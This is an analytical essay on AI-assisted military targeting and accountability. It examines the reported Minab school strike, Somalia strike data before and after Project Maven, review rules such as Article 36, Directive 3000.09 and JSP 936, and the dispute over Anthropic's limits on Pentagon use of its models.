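Hierarchical command puts scarce specialists where they can see the most targets. A headquarters can employ lawyers and analysts of civilian harm, maintain the no-strike list and keep a file on each decision, and a named commander is accountable for the result. When headquarters staff find a mistake, they can fix it for every unit with a single correction.

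If a hundred units draw on one database entry, an error in it reaches all of them, and extra reviewers who trust the entry will not catch it. A bad rule can do more damage than a bad entry because it affects every file. If a headquarters defines membership of an armed group too broadly, for example, its staff can follow procedure perfectly and still approve strikes on civilians.

Distributed units base their decisions on what they have just seen. A crew that misjudges a vehicle usually makes that mistake once, with a small weapon. But forty strikes that each kill four civilians cause as many deaths as one that kills 160, and they attract far less attention. Units can also come to apply different standards, so that one battalion requires two sensors to call a target "confirmed" and the next requires only a glance at a screen. People on the spot can also make very large errors, as when the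 crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The deadliest reported strike of the Iran war began with an outdated entry in American databases, which still listed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a military site. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guards base. The building had belonged to the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance by 2016. By 2018 the site had painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's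 *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

One analyst noticed the change in about 2019. A US official told the Associated Press that the discovery was not shared widely enough between intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg attributes this to the analyst recording the finding in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. One of CNN's sources also described a separate tool whose findings never reached the database. The three accounts are consistent, although the outlets may have spoken to some of the same anonymous officials.

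Commanders had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the platform on which staff develop targets displayed alerts about old intelligence, and that CNN's sources said senior officers received messages that it "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything in time. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that the commanders approved the targets anyway, and that two of the sources blamed "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the first days. How hard that decision is to defend depends partly on how many entries carried an alert, because if most entries carried one, the alerts gave commanders little help in finding the dangerous ones.

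Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) takes this from a New York Times report on the military's preliminary findings.

On 28 February, a school day, bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab called parents and asked them to collect their children. Some families had already left when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school. Missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, and the US is the only country in the war known to operate it, according to Just Security.

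Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182:

- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children.
- Airwars, a London group that documents civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. It puts the total between 157 and 168.
- Iranian officials give a figure of more than 175, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
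- Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN.

The highest figure may come from confusion, since the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total. Airwars' list of names also includes 34 adults, far more than 14.

### Fewer staff and more software

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that in 2022 the Pentagon began building an organisation to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg.

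Wes Bryant, who worked in one of the offices that Hegseth cut, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He also said the list was already well known to be out of date when he worked there, so even a full staff might not have reached the Minab entry in time.

There is less evidence about AI. Bloomberg reported that staff used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. It also reported that some Central Command personnel expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

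Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, overstates the article, which lists AI as one of several causes. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported only that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame.

### The findings are still secret

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. President Trump said in June that he did not think the US had hit the school. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever establish what happened.

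Within a week, Cohen reports, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant intelligence to explain what happened. A US official said that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced it, but another source said the two could have run at the same time.

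The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The official attributed the delay to the number of failures, some of them years old. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain its operations after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members, so only a handful of officers could read them. Other commanders, who were still bombing Iran, could have used the interviews to avoid a similar mistake. A main argument for hierarchy is that headquarters can correct a mistake once for every unit, but here it reportedly kept the necessary information from its own forces.

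### Why "human error" and "AI error" both fall short

The term "AI error" is misleading here because the published accounts describe an outdated entry, not a model that mistook a playground for a barracks. The entry was correct when someone first made it but became wrong when the building became a school, probably before Project Maven started in 2017. Crootof therefore argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets is to blame and would have been dangerous with or without AI.

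But software may have contributed. It helped staff prepare the first day's long list of targets, which left less time for each. Some staff may also have skipped checking for old intelligence because they thought MSS had done it. That would be a failure of training and design, even if every function worked as Palantir intended.

"Human error" covers very different acts. The analyst correctly recognised the school, but someone else had set up two systems that did not share corrections, officials had cut the staff who might have asked questions, and commanders reportedly saw a warning and went ahead. Bypassing a warning to save time is a decision to accept a risk, so it needs a different remedy from a typing mistake.

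American officials have often preferred to describe strikes that harm civilians as accidents. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with several cases, including a 2015 attack on a hospital that a general told senators US forces had "mistakenly struck". Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that the Minab attack was a blameless mistake, because attackers have a duty to verify targets. It also points out that a serious violation of the laws of war can be a war crime if committed recklessly. Investigators therefore need to know who saw the alerts and how those people interpreted them.

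### Where the strike could have been stopped

| Point in the chain | Reported failure | Change that might have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **After the conversion** | The entry still described a military site | Entries expire unless an analyst renews them with recent evidence |
| **About 2019** | The correction stayed in a separate tool | Any analyst can attach a doubt to the entry itself, where target developers will see it |
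| **Shortly before the war** | Commanders bypassed the alerts | The software blocks the target until someone outside the targeting staff clears it |
| **Final review** | No civilian-harm official examined the site | A specialist must examine every building close to civilian sites |
| **28 February** | Missiles hit a school full of children | Staff obtain a new image before launch |

Most of these changes would require a stricter hierarchy. Delegating approval would probably not have helped, because the missiles came from far away. A ship's captain with authority to approve the strike would have received the same coordinates and had no better view of the school.

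In 2019, a distributed network would have helped most by spreading information rather than authority. Ukraine's Delta links each entry to the person who reported it. A similar link could have put the analyst in touch with the target developers, though someone would still have had to decide which description was right.

Getting a new image would have taken little time. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that an image should only be the start of checking a target. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which gives some reason for haste, since missiles can be moved. But the buildings were fixed, and a separate entry for each would have let commanders attack the base without aiming at the school.

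### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, and it can't show whether AI generally raises or lowers the number of civilians killed. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published with The Intercept, looks for a pattern in Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

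| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed, minimum count** | 25 | 79 |
| **Minimum deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian casualties** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain and could easily have arisen by chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

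The US also changed its rules that year. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The government also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the harm even if software played no part.

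The comparison is also harder because the looser rules came in nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes many strikes under the new standard. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders can't compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the figures support this. They do not rule out that looser rules would have killed even more people without the software. They also cannot separate the effect of delegation from that of AI, because the US introduced both at about the same time.

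Anyone repeating the study now would have less official information. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it announced at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026.

### Mistakes by people on the spot

The 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha is one of the better-documented examples of an AI detection followed by a local decision. Most American sensors were watching the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book about the programme, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a passenger, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive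 press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the special forces did not know who was in the car, although they were only 300 metres away. The software gave the commander one more possible threat to handle during a raid, but no information about the passengers.

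The 2015 attack on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz shows how local and central checks can fail together, although it did not involve AI. A ground commander authorised a strike on a building he could not see. American investigators found that the gunship's data links had failed and that its crew chose the hospital by eye because it resembled the building they were looking for. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list. The crew sent the coordinates shortly before firing, but nobody at headquarters matched them to the list in time. The attack killed 42 staff and patients.

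Both attacks involved American forces, which have a strong hierarchy above the local commander, so they are imperfect evidence about a distributed force such as Ukraine's. The disputed killing of a Russian soldier who had raised his hands involved one man rather than a building full of civilians. Ukraine's counts of detections and hits do not show how often crews hit the wrong target.

A shortage of known cases would not show that distributed units rarely make mistakes. A small drone that hits a car leaves little for a satellite to photograph, and investigators often cannot reach the front. The crew may have the only video, and its government may not want to release it during the war. A shortage would not be evidence of a cover-up either, because many civilians have left the villages where drone crews fight, so some kinds of error may be less common there.

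The same caution applies to the list of known American mistakes, which is long partly because many journalists and researchers look for them and many officials are willing to talk.

### The records an investigator needs

Even a hierarchy with large archives may not be able to tell whether AI helped choose a target. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped identify targets for the operation. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether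 this strike was among those the officer had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used in choosing targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard notice on intelligence products generated with AI, but the notice would help an investigator only if it remained attached to the information in the strike file.

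Under either structure, an investigator would need these records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| **Every version of the target entry, with the date and source of the evidence** | When did the entry become wrong? |
| **Corrections and doubts, including those in other systems** | Who knew, and who should have known? |
| **Warnings, with the name of anyone who dismissed them and the reason** | Did someone overlook the risk or accept it? |
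| **The software and model version, with its inputs and outputs** | Did AI find the target, rank it or only display it? |
| **The approver's name and authority, the harm estimate and the legal advice** | Was the decision within the rules, and what was it based on? |
| **Sensor data from before and after the strike** | Did the weapon hit the intended object, and who was there? |
| **Reports from witnesses, hospitals and aid groups** | Whom did the sensors miss? |
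| **Changes made after the investigation** | Could the same fault cause another strike? |

A headquarters can collect most of this in one place. In a 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But a headquarters can also restrict access to everything, as Central Command reportedly did after Minab.

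Distributed units can lose their records along with their equipment, so their software would need to copy the records elsewhere automatically whenever it had a link. If another brigade held a copy, a commander would find it harder to hide a mistake. But an enemy who captured one brigade's server might then learn how its neighbours find their targets, so the brigades would need to encrypt the copies and limit who could open them.

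Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk was that nobody would check a decision afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine had made it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis said militaries rarely asked for their AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, so they did not get them.

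## Who outside the chain of command can check the system?

A complete record of a strike is of little use to the public if only the command that carried it out can read it. Legislators, auditors, judges, government lawyers and software suppliers can each check some part of an AI targeting system, but some can make a military disclose far more than others. Most of their powers concern weapons a state plans to buy or money it has already spent, and they have rarely obtained the file on an individual strike.

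### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, China and Russia. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons as a matter of policy.

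Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. Under the narrow view, a program that ranks buildings is not a weapon because it does not apply force. Armies have never submitted their maps and radios for legal review, and a commander who receives a bad ranking still has a duty to verify the target. The broad view relies on the phrase "means or method". An army that used to choose people to attack from analysts' files and now starts from a score out of 100 has arguably changed its method of warfare.

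The broad view fits the text better for software that nominates targets, though applying it to a program that schedules flights would be a stretch. But a review at the time of purchase may miss what matters most. For example, the reported lowering of Lavender's cut-off score would have changed whom Israeli forces could attack without any change to the code. A useful review would therefore have to set limits on such settings and be repeated after major updates.

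Even then, Article 36 would not provide an outside check, because the state's own lawyers carry out the review and the treaty does not require them to publish it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, binds the whole department, including the combatant commands. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons must be approved before formal development and again before forces receive them, by three senior officials at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times.

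The directive has several gaps:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review.
- Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt if an operator supervises them.
- The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported.
- The directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.
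- It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

The last exclusion matters most for targeting. The Maven Smart System (MSS) can rank a thousand targets without the senior review because a person approves the strike and another system fires the weapon. That would change if the software could fire the weapon itself.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds another problem in the rule that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may find and attack each tank separately. If they may, a weapon could search for its own targets and still be classed as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review.

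The reviewers all work for the Pentagon, which told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the reviewers reject a weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for a policy on AI in all national security systems and for standard methods of testing it. Both could cover software like MSS. But the memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, leaves accountability with commanders and agency heads and gives external regulators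 no such role.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They apply to AI across defence, including the planning and targeting tools that the American directive leaves out. They implement five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer who oversees compliance.

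JSP 936 binds the ministry and the armed forces, and the ministry can write its requirements into contracts with suppliers. It is internal policy rather than law, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. The published version still dates from November 2024.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the ministry's own progress. But the ministry has not released the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. Members of Parliament can read the principles that apply to the Digital Targeting Web, but not the questions its developers have to answer.

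| | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binds** | States that have joined the treaty | The Pentagon | Britain's defence ministry and armed forces |
| **Covers decision-support software** | Disputed | No, unless it forms part of a weapon system | Yes |
| **Who reviews** | The state's own lawyers | Senior Pentagon officials | Officials and officers in the ministry |
| **Duty to publish individual reviews** | None | None | None |

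### Legislatures, auditors and courts

Bodies outside the defence ministries have stronger powers on paper.

| | Legislature | Auditors and inspectors | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Committees can subpoena witnesses and papers, normally with the majority's support | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to agency records; the defence secretary can block an inspector general's inquiry on security grounds | Judges review contracts but generally refuse to review the choice of targets |
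| **Britain** | Committees can call for evidence, but ministers can withhold secrets | The National Audit Office has a legal right to the documents it needs | Judges can review ministers' decisions; a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses |
| **Israel** | A parliamentary subcommittee questions intelligence officials in secret | The State Comptroller can demand documents from the military | The Supreme Court hears petitions against military policy |
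| **Ukraine** | Parliament can set up investigative commissions | The Accounting Chamber audits spending; the anti-corruption bureau can search and seize | Criminal courts can try soldiers for war crimes |

In July 2026 more than two dozen Democratic senators sent the Pentagon a letter asking for an unclassified account of the Minab inquiry and a plan to prevent another such strike. They gave it a week to respond. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was continuing. Because the senators were in the minority, they could not issue a subpoena on their own.

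The Pentagon made its admission about the two strikes in Yemen because Congress had already written a reporting requirement into law. Such a requirement works better than a letter because it does not depend on who controls a committee after a strike, but the Pentagon discloses only what the law requires.

GAO has obtained a good deal of information about MSS, but it audits programmes and spending, not individual strikes. American judges have not reviewed them either. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that courts could not second-guess the president's choice of a military target.

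British legislators have come closer to reviewing a single strike. In 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the intelligence about the threat Khan posed, but the government refused to show it the key papers on which ministers had based their decision, and the committee reported in 2017 without them. A statutory inquiry has more power, but the one Britain set up in 2022 to examine alleged unlawful killings by its special forces in Afghanistan came about a decade after the events.

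Israel's Supreme Court has done the most to set conditions for strikes on individuals. In 2006 it refused to ban targeted killings outright, but it required well-founded information about the person, arrest instead where feasible, and an independent investigation afterwards. The 20-second checks that officers described in Gaza seem unlikely to meet the first condition. But the court does not examine the file before each strike, and military lawyers decide which cases go to a criminal investigation. In 2018, almost four years after the 2014 Gaza war, the State Comptroller published a report on how Israel had applied international law during the fighting.

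In Ukraine, the best-known outside investigations have been about money. In August 2025 anti-corruption agencies exposed a scheme to overcharge the state for drones and jamming equipment. No comparable public inquiry appears to have examined how brigades approve strikes. Delta keeps its data indefinitely, so a future investigator may find more evidence than is available for most wars. But Ukraine's legislators have little incentive to start such an inquiry while the country is fighting an invasion.

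### Civilian protection and the bills in Congress

Some of the most useful checks come from specialists who work inside a defence ministry but outside the staffs that choose targets. In 2022 Congress wrote one such body into law, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to study past harm to civilians and help commanders avoid repeating it. The law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre but does not say how many people must work there, so it did little to protect the centre from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts.

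The same could happen to independent testing. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would give this office the job of checking autonomous weapons and military AI under realistic conditions. If both proposals took effect, the office would have to do more work with a third of its budget.

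The Senate committee's bill would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. It would also require:

- a way for operators to supervise a system, intervene and stop it;
- records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

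The records would help investigators most because they could show what part software played in a strike. The collection of incident reports would be less useful if staff treated an outdated database entry as a data problem and never reported it. The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

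The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. According to the House Armed Services Committee, it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and an instruction to update the policy on autonomous systems. LawAI notes that the previous year's defence act already required a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. That wording is not limited to weapons, so it could cover the language models in MSS.

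On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a bill negotiated by the House and Senate. The Pentagon does not have to follow any new provision until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

### May a supplier refuse?

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Negotiations failed, and in March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

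Federal courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

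On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote in late November.

The case for the company starts with a seller's ordinary freedom to choose its terms. Anthropic also knows its models' faults better than most buyers do, and it says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A defence secretary cannot remove a supplier's objection by cutting an office's budget. The Pentagon could have bought a different model without labelling the company a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that other American firms could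 now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The case for the government is that voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive, and that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander using software from 20 companies would have to follow 20 sets of company rules, and a company could reinterpret its rules during a war. The appeals court warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

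Companies have the strongest case for refusing a use before they sign a contract, because the government can still buy elsewhere. The government's objection is strongest when a company can switch off a working system during an operation, because that may put soldiers' lives at risk. It has good reason to forbid this, and Trump's June memorandum does so by requiring contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling AI systems or changing them without approval. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. This termination rule puts pressure on companies that only want to negotiate limits in advance.

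An "any lawful use" term still excludes unlawful strikes, but the government's own lawyers would interpret the law. No supplier would be in a position to object, and few courts would be willing to hear a case about a target.

Suppliers are a weak check on targeting. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered generating lists of targets for people to approve, as Claude did in the Iran war. Project Maven continued after Google left, and Microsoft restricted an Israeli unit only after press reports.

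### What states have promised one another

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea opposed. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the secretary-general to gather states' views. Another resolution that month arranged further talks on autonomous weapons. Neither resolution is legally binding. The UN had hoped for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security's article notes that governments still disagree about how to define them.

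A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced non-binding recommendations that states keep humans responsible, test their systems, train the people who use them and carry out legal reviews.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | Positions of major powers |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | The US and China endorsed it; Israel attended but did not |
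| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | The US endorsed it; China did not |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it; the US and China did not |

None of these texts gives anyone the right to inspect a targeting system. Governments guard the software because its data can reveal their intelligence sources and its errors can show an enemy how to hide. Inspecting it would also be harder than inspecting a chemical factory, where inspectors can take samples. A military could show inspectors one version of a program and install another the next day, and the same platform may handle fuel deliveries as well as strikes.

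Investigators could examine strikes instead of software. Additional Protocol I already provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate serious violations of the laws of war if the states involved consent. The commission has existed since 1991 but opened its first investigation only in 2017, into an explosion that killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine. After American forces attacked its hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an investigation. The commission offered its services, but the United States and Afghanistan did not consent.
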